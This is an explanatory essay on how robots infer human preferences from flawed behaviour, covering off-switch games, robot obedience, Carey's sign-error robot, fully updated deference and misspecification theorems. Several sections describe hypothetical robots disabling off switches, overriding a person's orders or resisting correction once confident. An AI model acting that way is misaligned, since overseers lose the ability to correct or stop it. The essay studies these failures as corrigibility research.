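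People disagree about how many assumptions a robot would need outside such tasks. One reader of Armstrong's post thought that natural assumptions were plentiful, and compared the result to finding that 0 doesn't solve an equation and concluding that the equation must be very hard. Suppose, he said, that he goes to the kitchen, picks up a knife and makes a sandwich. He could have stabbed himself instead, so a robot could reject any reward function that says he wanted to. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject. But he thought that many wrong ones would still be simpler than the right one, and that excluding them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. He wanted to see the reader's assumptions spelled out before he trusted them.

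Another reader suggested looking for a simple reward function that the person is good at maximising, but added that this tends to find simple intermediate goals instead of what the person ultimately wants. A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes an "evolutionary prior", which scores each planner by the average reward it would earn across randomly chosen reward functions and treats high-scoring planners as more probable. This would count against both the cake-hater and the creature of habit, whose planners would do badly on most reward functions. But the highest-scoring planner is perfectly rational, and with the cake-lover's reward function it would also eat cake every night. Without another assumption, a robot with this prior would probably lean towards thinking that the woman on the sofa wants to be there.

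Some behaviour looks like a mistake whatever the person wants. Suppose someone trades an apple and an egg for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. She has lost an egg for nothing. If she then trades the apple for ten eggs, she evidently cares about eggs. A robot could infer that one of her trades was an error, perhaps because she overlooks small losses. But it would still have to assume that she doesn't enjoy trading for its own sake.

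Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says that people have misread the paper both as irrelevant and as a claim that nobody can know anything about preferences. He describes an optimistic scenario and a pessimistic one. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", and the robot infers the general categories from them. Once it has a rough concept of a preference, it can learn much more from novels, encyclopaedias and psychology papers.

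In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled in the brain for a robot to separate them using a few examples. Armstrong thinks that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. A robot that generalised from a few labelled biases might therefore put many preferences in the wrong category. Reading the psychology papers wouldn't fix this, because without some grasp of what a preference is, the robot would learn only that people write such papers. Greater intelligence wouldn't help either, since the problem is in how the robot categorises preferences and biases. Armstrong doesn't decide between this scenario and the optimistic one.

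In Armstrong's own research programme, as *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes it, a robot would first collect simple judgements that A is better than B, together with the mental model the person was using at the time. It would then combine them, starting with the person's preferences about her own preferences, an order of priority that is itself a normative assumption. If the woman on the sofa wishes she cared less about comfort, for example, the robot would consider that wish before weighing her comfort against her exercise.

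### What she says, and what is in her head

The woman might say that if she had more self-control, she would be exercising right now. The theorems still apply, because speech is also behaviour and a complete policy already includes everything she would say. The degenerate cake-lover, for instance, says whatever he says because he loves saying it. Armstrong compares this to a dishonest politician's speech, which a listener would be unwise to take literally. Still, it seems perverse for a robot to ignore the woman's words. It can learn from them if it assumes that she is usually honest and knows herself fairly well, but it can't derive these modest assumptions from her behaviour.

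A reader of *Learning human preferences* suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Both presumably reflect the same wants, so where they differ, at least one must be biased. For example, people tend to approve of more patient choices than the ones they make. The comparison alone doesn't show which to trust, and the reader accepted that a robot would still need some labelled examples, though perhaps fewer.

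*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as one reason to learn from people's feedback instead of their demonstrations. But feedback doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that any such method has to assume some model of how people's preferences arise from their reward functions. They tested whether people can be influenced to express preferences that fit a chosen model, which would reduce misspecification without changing the model.

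A robot might also learn how a person plans from tasks where her wants are already known, as Shah and colleagues tried with simulated people. It would then have to assume that she plans in much the same way when her wants are unknown.

Armstrong gives an example in which even complete knowledge of how an agent works leaves its wants open, although information about the brain could separate explanations that the policy can't. The agent's entire program is to keep pressing the first of two buttons and to switch to the other each time someone else presses a third. Perhaps it always wants to press the first button, and the third interferes with its mind, like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it always wants to press the second, and the third releases it from an annoying obligation. Or the third button might change which of the others it enjoys. One reader thought that biology could settle the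 question, since a change that reduced the agent's evolutionary fitness would count as damage. This assumes that an agent wants whatever is good for its fitness, which Armstrong and Mindermann reject for people.

Their own example is more hopeful. Alice is playing poker with Bob and must decide whether to call his bet or fold. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think his confidence means he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, because one rewards winning and the other rewards losing.

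If someone could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program, the two cases would look different. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But the reader would have to know that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and neurons aren't labelled. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in real life one could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. If she then called only with the better hand, most people would conclude that she wanted the money, because they would assume she wasn't trying to lose and failing every time.

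## Whether deferring to the person makes up for a wrong error model

If a helper can't tell a person's wants from her mistakes by observing her behaviour, it might still be safe as long as it stays unsure what she wants and lets her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a small CIRL game. The robot can carry out a plan at once, which includes disabling its off switch, propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The plan is worth U to the person, and the robot being off is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

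Suppose the robot's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A person who never errs allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, the gain is small but still positive.

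The gain shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision at rate ε, waiting is worth 6(1 − ε) − 4ε = 6 − 10ε, which beats acting only if ε is below 0.4. The direction of her mistakes matters too. If she approves everything, like the owner of the house with hidden flaws, waiting is worth 2 and the off switch gains her nothing. If she stops every bad plan but also stops good ones at rate ε, waiting is worth 6 − 6ε. Once ε exceeds two-thirds, the robot does better by ignoring her, which gives it a reason to disable the switch.

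For a noisily rational person and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her decisions depending on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if its best guess were overruled at random with the same probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

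*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot holds and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It describes the earlier assumptions, a bell curve and a specific noise model, as typically unrealistic.

A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

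Even a small chance of misunderstanding the answer can make a confident robot stop asking. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant that can book a hotel for Alice or ask her first. The assistant thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear her answer. If it mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, one time in fifty, asking is worth about 39.7, so it books without asking. He adds that the theorem assumes a robot that maximises expected reward and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, and that exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

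### Asking at six in the morning

Suppose the helper is considering getting the woman on the sofa out of bed at six, as a personal trainer would. The plan is worth +10 if she wants exercise and −10 if she wants comfort, and the helper starts out 60% sure that she wants exercise. The helper can insist or ask her first. Assume that her answer at six matches how she behaves at that hour. She then refuses 70% of the time if she wants exercise but is short-sighted, and 95% of the time if she wants comfort.

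Insisting is worth 2, as before. Asking is worth 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.6, so a helper with the correct error model would insist. A helper using the noise model would think she gave the wrong answer 27% of the time, whichever she wanted. It would expect 6 − 2.7 = 3.3 from asking, so it would ask, but would actually get 1.6. The wrong error model makes this helper more deferential, and its choice is worth 0.4 less each morning. Many people would gladly accept that loss to keep the right to refuse.

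But the helper also learns from her answers. Under the noise model, each refusal divides the odds that she wants exercise by 2.7. After two refusals in a row, it puts the probability that she wants exercise at 17% and calculates that asking again is worth −1.0. If it considers one morning at a time, it stops asking and leaves her in bed. A short-sighted woman refuses on 70% of mornings, so there is about an even chance that this happens in the first two days.

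If the helper asked on Sunday evening instead, and she answered according to her plans, asking would be worth close to 6. The off-switch game cannot represent this difference, because the person answers only once. To choose the better moment, a helper would already need part of an error model, namely that her Sunday answers are more reliable.

### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders from the same person. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The paper measures success by the *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward the robot earns compared with one that always obeys.

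If the robot's model of the person is right, the advantage is never negative. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the person never gives a bad one. If she is less reliable, the robot uses her past orders to work out what she wants and eventually obeys only her good ones. The less rational she is, the more the robot can gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

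The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated choices among ten actions that differed in ten features, like the speed or comfort of a car. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have, but still ended up with the full advantage. Robots that were missing features obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot's model can also give it no reason to ever obey a particular order. Suppose it can push a lever up, pull it down or leave it alone, and believes that whatever she gains from one movement she loses from the other. Then one of the movements is always at least as good as leaving the lever alone, so the robot has no reason to obey an order to do that.

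A wrong β did less harm. A robot that picks the single reward function under which a person's orders are most probable takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a different β only rescales its estimate. A fully Bayesian robot also weighs her orders against its initial beliefs, so β affects its choices. Milli and colleagues consider this an advantage of the simpler method.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" also proposes a way to detect missing features. A robot that estimates the person's reward function by maximum likelihood should nearly always agree with a single order, since some reward function usually makes that order the best choice. The paper's robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks whether it would agree with each order taken alone. If it would disagree with too many, it obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when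 features were missing and about as well when none were.

The test would not catch the mistake about the woman on the sofa. Suppose that each evening she wants exercise, but each morning she orders the helper to take her to the gym or let her sleep, and on seven mornings out of ten she orders sleep. Each order makes sense on its own, so the helper passes the test. It then infers from the ten orders, at odds of 55 to 1, that she wants comfort. When she next asks for the gym, the odds fall only to 20 to 1, so it overrides her. A helper that always obeyed would take her to the gym three mornings in ten, but this one treats her requests for the gym as the mistakes and never takes her.

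Milli and colleagues simulated only noisily rational people. They acknowledge that real people are not noisily rational, and recommend that robots "err on the side of obedience" for now.

### A robot with a bug

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a programmer's mistake in the robot itself. The person's reward depends on θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ, so nothing the person tells it changes its choice. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so she loses 50. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the game is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05 to her on average.

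Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot thinks continuing is worth at least 2 and being off is worth 0. It ignores the switch for the same reason it ignores her advice. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, she can order the safe action and then press the switch if the robot takes the risky one. That strategy earns 0.9 on average.

The protection disappears if the faulty robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work. The robot takes that route because it would otherwise have to obey every press of the switch, and its model allows for some presses being mistakes.

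Carey then tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes robots that work properly shut down too, so they do no useful work. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch carries even a small penalty. It fails if avoiding the switch brings a small benefit, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

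The earlier theorems still hold, but they don't cover a sign error, because they assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence. The designers could have made the robot unsure about the sign as well, but Carey thinks this would require uncertainty about everything that might matter, which is far beyond what anyone can compute. People want an off switch for the occasions when other safeguards have failed, so he would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove. He thinks CIRL could describe such a system, but he doesn't construct one.

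### When the robot has nothing left to learn

A robot that defers because it is unsure may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that it may stop even sooner. Suppose a robot pursues one goal until its programmers reach for the off switch. It concludes that this goal was wrong, which leaves two others that are equally likely. Pursuing the right one is worth 10, the wrong one 0, and a mixture of the two 5. If people would achieve 6 without the robot, it should let them switch it off rather than pursue the mixture. But it could instead avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that one for nearly 10.

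In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, and accept that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what else the robot can learn from, as well as on whether its confidence is justified.

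A robot that avoided being switched off would do little harm if it then learned what people really want. But Arbital expects that any learning rule anyone can now write would leave the robot far from knowing this, even after it had seen all the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to switch it off, pointing out that it doesn't know the colour. It asks them, and once they tell it red, it has no further reason to defer to them.

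The same article reports an exchange between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell objected that the paperclip AI could exist only if its designers had given every other human preference a probability of zero. He argued that a robot with broad initial beliefs would remain unsure, act cautiously and ask permission. It would refuse to be switched off so that it could keep observing only if it were certain that observing was harmless. He added that a robot with a slightly wrong reward function, which got people 99.9% of the possible reward, would probably still do far better for them than they could alone.

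Yudkowsky answered that the robot doesn't need to be certain before it stops asking. It stops when it expects further evidence not to be worth getting, and then acts on the average of whatever it still believes. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He said that a robot with a perfect learning rule would never need to be switched off, but a robot with a missing line of code would not let anyone restore it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

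In the example of the woman on the sofa, the robot with the noise model began with reasonable beliefs about what she wants, giving "wants exercise" an even chance. It still became almost certain of the opposite because it had ruled out short-sightedness. Russell's requirement therefore has to cover the error model as well as the reward function. The robot also has her preference backwards, which is a larger mistake than 0.1%.

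The robot that allowed for both noise and short-sightedness stayed almost undecided, with odds of about 1.3 to 1 in favor of exercise. While it expects to learn from her answers, it has a reason to ask her. If it stopped expecting to learn from them, it would act on those odds, as Yudkowsky describes, and get her up every day for an expected gain of about 1.3.

### Giving the person control in one move

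The proof by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac seems to imply that a person can control even a robot that starts out nearly certain of the wrong goal, since in their block game the person always gets the wide shape when a block is placed at the side. They call such a robot corrigible, though nobody in the game tries to switch it off.

This control depends on people who want the tall shape avoiding the side, and they may have almost no reason to. Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a 1% probability. In the proof's calculation, a person imagines how a slightly erratic literal robot would respond to each move. With the robot's β set to 1, someone who wants the tall shape gains only about 0.017 points by starting at the top, when a finished shape is worth 2. A perfectly rational person would still always start at the top, but a noisily rational person with β = 1 would do so only 50.4%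 of the time, so the robot would learn very little from a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when the robot starts with a low belief in the wide shape, the person's rationality has to grow exponentially with the robot's for the signal to stay clear.

The person must also know her goal and choose the move that signals it. If staying in bed signals a wish for comfort, the pragmatic helper gives a short-sighted woman comfort every morning she gives in. It responds to her actions, including her mistakes, more readily than a literal helper would.

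Other recent work looks for reasons to defer that would still hold once the robot has learned all it can. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent which cares about respecting people's preferences would care whether it evaded an order that expresses them, even if everything afterwards went the same way. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by Thornley for an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time and would not need to be uncertain about its goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an assistance game in which the person can send a shutdown command and the robot can block it. As its title indicates, it argues that the robot needs uncertainty, gaps in its preferences, and some considerations that outrank others however large the others become.

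A robot built in one of these ways might obey the woman even when it was sure she was wrong. But if she asks on Sunday for help getting up and tells it at six on Monday to go away, it would still need to know which order to obey.

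## Theorems and simulations on the cost of a wrong error model

A robot needs an error model to interpret what a person says and does, whether it obeys her or overrides her, and that model will always be wrong to some extent. The resulting harm is hard to measure with real people. As Chan and colleagues point out, experimenters can't give a volunteer one particular bias, because people have mixtures of biases, including some that nobody has identified yet. Experimenters also can't observe a volunteer's true reward function directly. If they asked her to describe it, they would need an error model to interpret her answer, and they might never find out if that model was wrong.

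Researchers therefore simulate people, so that they can set the bias and its strength and compare the reward function the robot infers with the true one. But they invent the errors. A simulated short-sighted person follows the same formula at every step and often has no other faults.

### A small error that ruins the inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct error model is good enough. Their robot picks the θ that makes the person's actions most probable under its model. They measure how wrong the robot is about what she wants by the squared distance between this θ and the true one. They measure how wrong the error model is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real probabilities of her actions and the model's, which is 0 when the two agree. If she takes one of two options 70%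 of the time and the model predicts 60%, the divergence is about 0.02.

The first result applies when actions form a continuous range, like the positions of a steering wheel. Whatever error model the robot uses and whatever actions it has seen, there is a possible person whose behavior differs from the model as little as we like but whose true θ is very far from the one the robot infers.

We can picture their example as a slider that runs from 0 to 1. Someone with a θ near 1 likes high settings, and someone with a θ near 0 likes low ones. The robot sees a person choose exactly 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with a θ below 0.001 greatly overrate the settings in a tiny interval around 1, and are a billion times as likely to choose them as the noise model predicts. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, they choose a setting inside it less than once in a million tries, so the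 noise model still describes them almost perfectly. Yet for a robot that knew about this error, a choice of exactly 1 would be overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0.

Hong and colleagues doubt that such people exist, because the fault would have to affect exactly the actions that the robot happens to see, but not almost identical ones.

### When small errors stay small

Their second result is more encouraging but requires two assumptions. The first is that exactly one θ fits the data best. They admit that this assumption is rather strong, but they make it to set aside the separate problem that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

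The second assumption is *strong log-concavity*. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Such a curve has only one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again as θ rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets even better.

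Under these assumptions, the expected squared error in θ is at most (2/c) × D, where D is the divergence at the true θ, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. The bound follows from how well each θ fits a large amount of data, measured by the average log probability of her actions. No model can fit better than her real policy, and at the true θ the robot's model falls short of that by D. The robot's best estimate can therefore fit better than the true θ by at most D. Log-concavity means that a point at distance d from the best estimate fits worse by at least (c/2)d², so if d is the distance to the true θ, (c/2)d² can't be more than D.

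The bound on the squared distance is linear in the divergence, so a designer would have to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the bound on the distance. The bound also guarantees little when the noise model is badly wrong. In the exercise example, where the model predicts that someone who wants exercise will go 73% of the time but she goes only 30%, the divergence is 0.40.

Hong and colleagues also work out the bound for particular biases. If the person discounts with γ* and the robot assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

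D ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. This is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the denominator is tiny for people who look far ahead. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of 0.04/0.0006 ≈ 67, which rules out almost nothing. They derive a similar formula for people with false beliefs about what their actions will lead to.

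The errors in their simulations were much less severe than this. They built three small grid worlds in which a person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. She had to avoid lava, and 30% of her steps went in the wrong direction. The robot had to infer the value of the goal, given that it was between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated their chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew no faster than the divergence. The divergence also predicted this error better than the size of the person's false belief did, because the same false belief changed her behaviour more on some maps than on others.

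The pattern held in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land on a pad. The robot had to infer the pad's location by watching pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. The players tended not to account properly for gravity, and crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the robot error models that mixed this network with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. The robot located the pad more accurately as the network's share increased.

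This is encouraging, but each improved model was made by mixing in more of the correct one. A psychologist who improves a theory of human error might fix one fault and leave another that the first had been cancelling out.

Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that a designer who relied on the bound when its conditions didn't hold could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

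### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion in two papers. In the first, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they ask whether a robot with unlimited data will infer a reward function that has exactly the same best policies as the true one. A robot that assumes perfect rationality is not guaranteed to do so if the person departs from that assumption in any way. A robot that assumes noisy rationality will succeed as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one, regardless of how she chooses among the other actions.

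The robot may also need to rank the policies that aren't best, for example because the best one is unavailable. In that case, noisy rationality tolerates only a wrong β, and causal entropy maximisation tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness. Consistent with this, Milli and colleagues found that a wrong β did little harm to their robots.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to a wrong belief about what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose a training course gives someone a reward of −905 now, for the effort, and 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.91, the course is worth 910 − 905 = 5 to her. But she is slightly short-sighted and discounts at 0.90, so she values it at 900 − 905 = −5 and turns it down. A robot that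 assumes she discounts at 0.91 will infer that the course isn't worth the effort to her.

The first paper counts an inferred reward function as either right or wrong, and suggests that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to nearly correct policies. The second, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, tests this idea with a measure of distance between reward functions. The measure first removes differences that don't affect how policies rank, such as extra rewards that cancel out over time, and then rescales both functions to the same size. At a distance of 0, the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and at a distance of 1, they rank them in opposite orders.

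If the robot's discount factor is even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5. The two could point in directions at least 60 degrees apart. The same is true if the robot is slightly wrong about what actions lead to. Errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse. If behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, as it does under noisy rationality, an arbitrarily small error can move the inferred reward function almost as far from the true one as possible. Skalse and Abate conclude that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences about real people.

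### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the papers measure errors. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 values one café 0.01 more than another, so she chooses it 50.25% of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.75%, the robot infers that she prefers the other café by 0.01. The squared error is 0.02² = 0.0004, so Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny mistake. Skalse and Abate would give it a distance of 1, because the robot has her preference backwards.

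If the robot only chooses between these two cafés, she loses 0.01 a visit. The loss could be much larger if the robot used its inference where more was at stake. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some new environments would amplify small differences between the inferred and true reward functions, so they bound the error in θ and give no guarantee about regret.

The two sets of theorems also offer different guarantees. Skalse and Abate require one that holds for every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues average over the data that one person would produce. Each of their experiments had only one unknown number, the value of a goal or the position of a pad, which excludes most of the reward functions that could mislead the robot.

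Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the designer would have to be sure the true one was still included. They object that in most real cases the data don't single out one reward function, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. They also suggest studying a more probabilistic definition of robustness. They don't settle whether their result about discount factors extends to hyperbolic discounting.

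### Options the person never had

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

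Such a mistake can reverse the robot's conclusion. Suppose a cyclist knows two routes to work, 10 km and 12 km long, and takes the shorter. The robot considers two equally likely hypotheses, that each kilometre lowers her reward by 0.5 or raises it by 0.5, and assumes noisy rationality with β = 1. If it has the correct two routes, it infers at odds of 2.7 to 1 that she prefers short rides. If it assumes her options were 5, 8 and 10 km, she appears to have taken the longest, and it infers at odds of 11 to 1 that she prefers long rides. Adding the 12 km route to that list lowers the odds for long rides to about 4 to 1.

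Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mistake a robot can make about a person's options, using 24 random cases of each. A simulated person demonstrated the best path she could across a grid with lava in it, and the robot inferred how she felt about lava and long journeys. They measured the robot's regret against a robot that knew her real options, so regret is negative if the mistake happened to help.

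| The robot's mistake | Did she have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Did both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added options she didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Did both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the robot usually ended up with as good a policy as if it had known the person's options. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret, the worst being 24.7. These can happen when the person has only poor options and picks the one that is worst on the robot's list, as with the cyclist.

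The first two rows are mirror images because, if the person would pick the same path from either list of options, swapping her list with the robot's turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is then zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

They suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people have many options, which reduces the risk of the worst cases. But this advice fails in the shopper example, where the robot wrongly assumed that she had more options than she did. The robot made the same mistake in their one test of a realistic bias. The simulated person thought that every path had to end at the goal, so she didn't consider the best one, which avoided the lava. She demonstrated a long path that crossed lava instead. The robot assumed she had rejected the better path, and had a regret of 0.67.

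### Biases as edits to one equation

Most of the errors above are either abstract or of a single kind. To compare many biases on equal terms, Chan and colleagues started from the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfectly rational planner values each situation:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a, and for every situation s′ that might come next, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of s′ and multiplies the sum by the probability P of reaching s′. It adds up the results to get the value of the action, then takes the action with the highest value. A computer begins with rough guesses for V and repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing.

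Chan and colleagues create each bias by changing one part of the equation.

| Part changed | Bias | How the simulated person plans |
|---|---|---|
| max | Noise | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
| P | Illusion of control | Exaggerates the chance of the likeliest outcome |
| P | Optimism or pessimism | Exaggerates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| r | Prospect bias | Is less sensitive to large gains and losses, and may weigh losses more heavily |
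| + | Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| γ | Myopia | Discounts the future too heavily, or ignores everything beyond a few steps |
| γ | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and then more gently |

Each bias has a number that sets its strength. For the illusion of control, the person's beliefs are the true probabilities raised to the power n and rescaled to add up to 1. If an action works 70% of the time and n is 2, she thinks it works 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84% of the time. At n = 1 her beliefs are accurate, and below 1 she thinks she has less control than she does.

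### Biases that make people easier to read

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three situations gave a reward, each with four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The robot watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact probability of each reward function. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true function. A robot that learned nothing would score ln 64 ≈ 4.16, and one that gave the true function a probability of 1 would score 0.

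They began with robots that knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person, although they had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. The best results came from strong optimism, from people who greatly underestimated their control (n = 0.1), and from a little noise (β = 10). At extreme strengths, the biases often made people harder to learn from.

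A rational person can behave identically under many different reward functions. If she always takes the better of two options, the robot can't tell whether it is better by 1 or by 2. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so with enough observations the robot can work out the difference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments the robot can learn nothing about the reward function from rational behaviour but can learn it completely from noisy behaviour.

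Short-sightedness can have the same effect. In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge into traffic. She cares about reaching a target speed, and the robot considers four possible reward functions. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars in much the same way under all four. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if she doesn't care much about speed, but if she cares a lot, she drives off the road to overtake the car in front.

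The robot learned almost nothing from the far-sighted driver. Its log loss was 1.383, about the same as guessing among four possibilities (ln 4 ≈ 1.386). The loss was 0.824 when the driver had a horizon of five steps and 0.690 with three steps, the latter equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of about 50%.

A second inference method produced the same pattern. The similarity between the inferred and true reward functions, where 1 means identical in direction, was 0.999 for a horizon of three steps, 0.940 for five and 0.350 for seven. The normalised return of a car acting on the inferred functions varied much less, at 0.94, 0.98 and 0.86, so the car could drive fairly well even when the inferred function was far from the true one.

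Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act irrationally, for instance short-sightedly, when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would help only if the robot's model of them accounted for the irrationality.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

When the robot instead assumed noisy rationality with β = 10, it did far worse. The harm from the wrong error model was much greater than any difference in performance between correctly modelled biases. In some cases, the robot would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

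In a small grid world, for example, one reward is at the top and another is at the bottom, and the person can look at most four steps ahead. She sees only the bottom reward from where she stands, so she goes there. The robot wrongly assumes that she compared the two, and infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller, even though her choice is no evidence of how she would compare them.

The robot didn't need an exact model to avoid most of the harm. In many cases, it only needed to know the type of bias, not its strength. It even did better than with the noise model when it confused the two kinds of myopia, assuming that the person discounted too heavily when she planned only a few steps ahead, or the reverse. This agrees with the simulations by Hong and colleagues, in which inference improved as the model came closer to the truth. But to learn more from a biased person than from a rational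 one, the robot still needs a precise model of her bias.

All of this assumes that somebody has told the robot which bias to expect.

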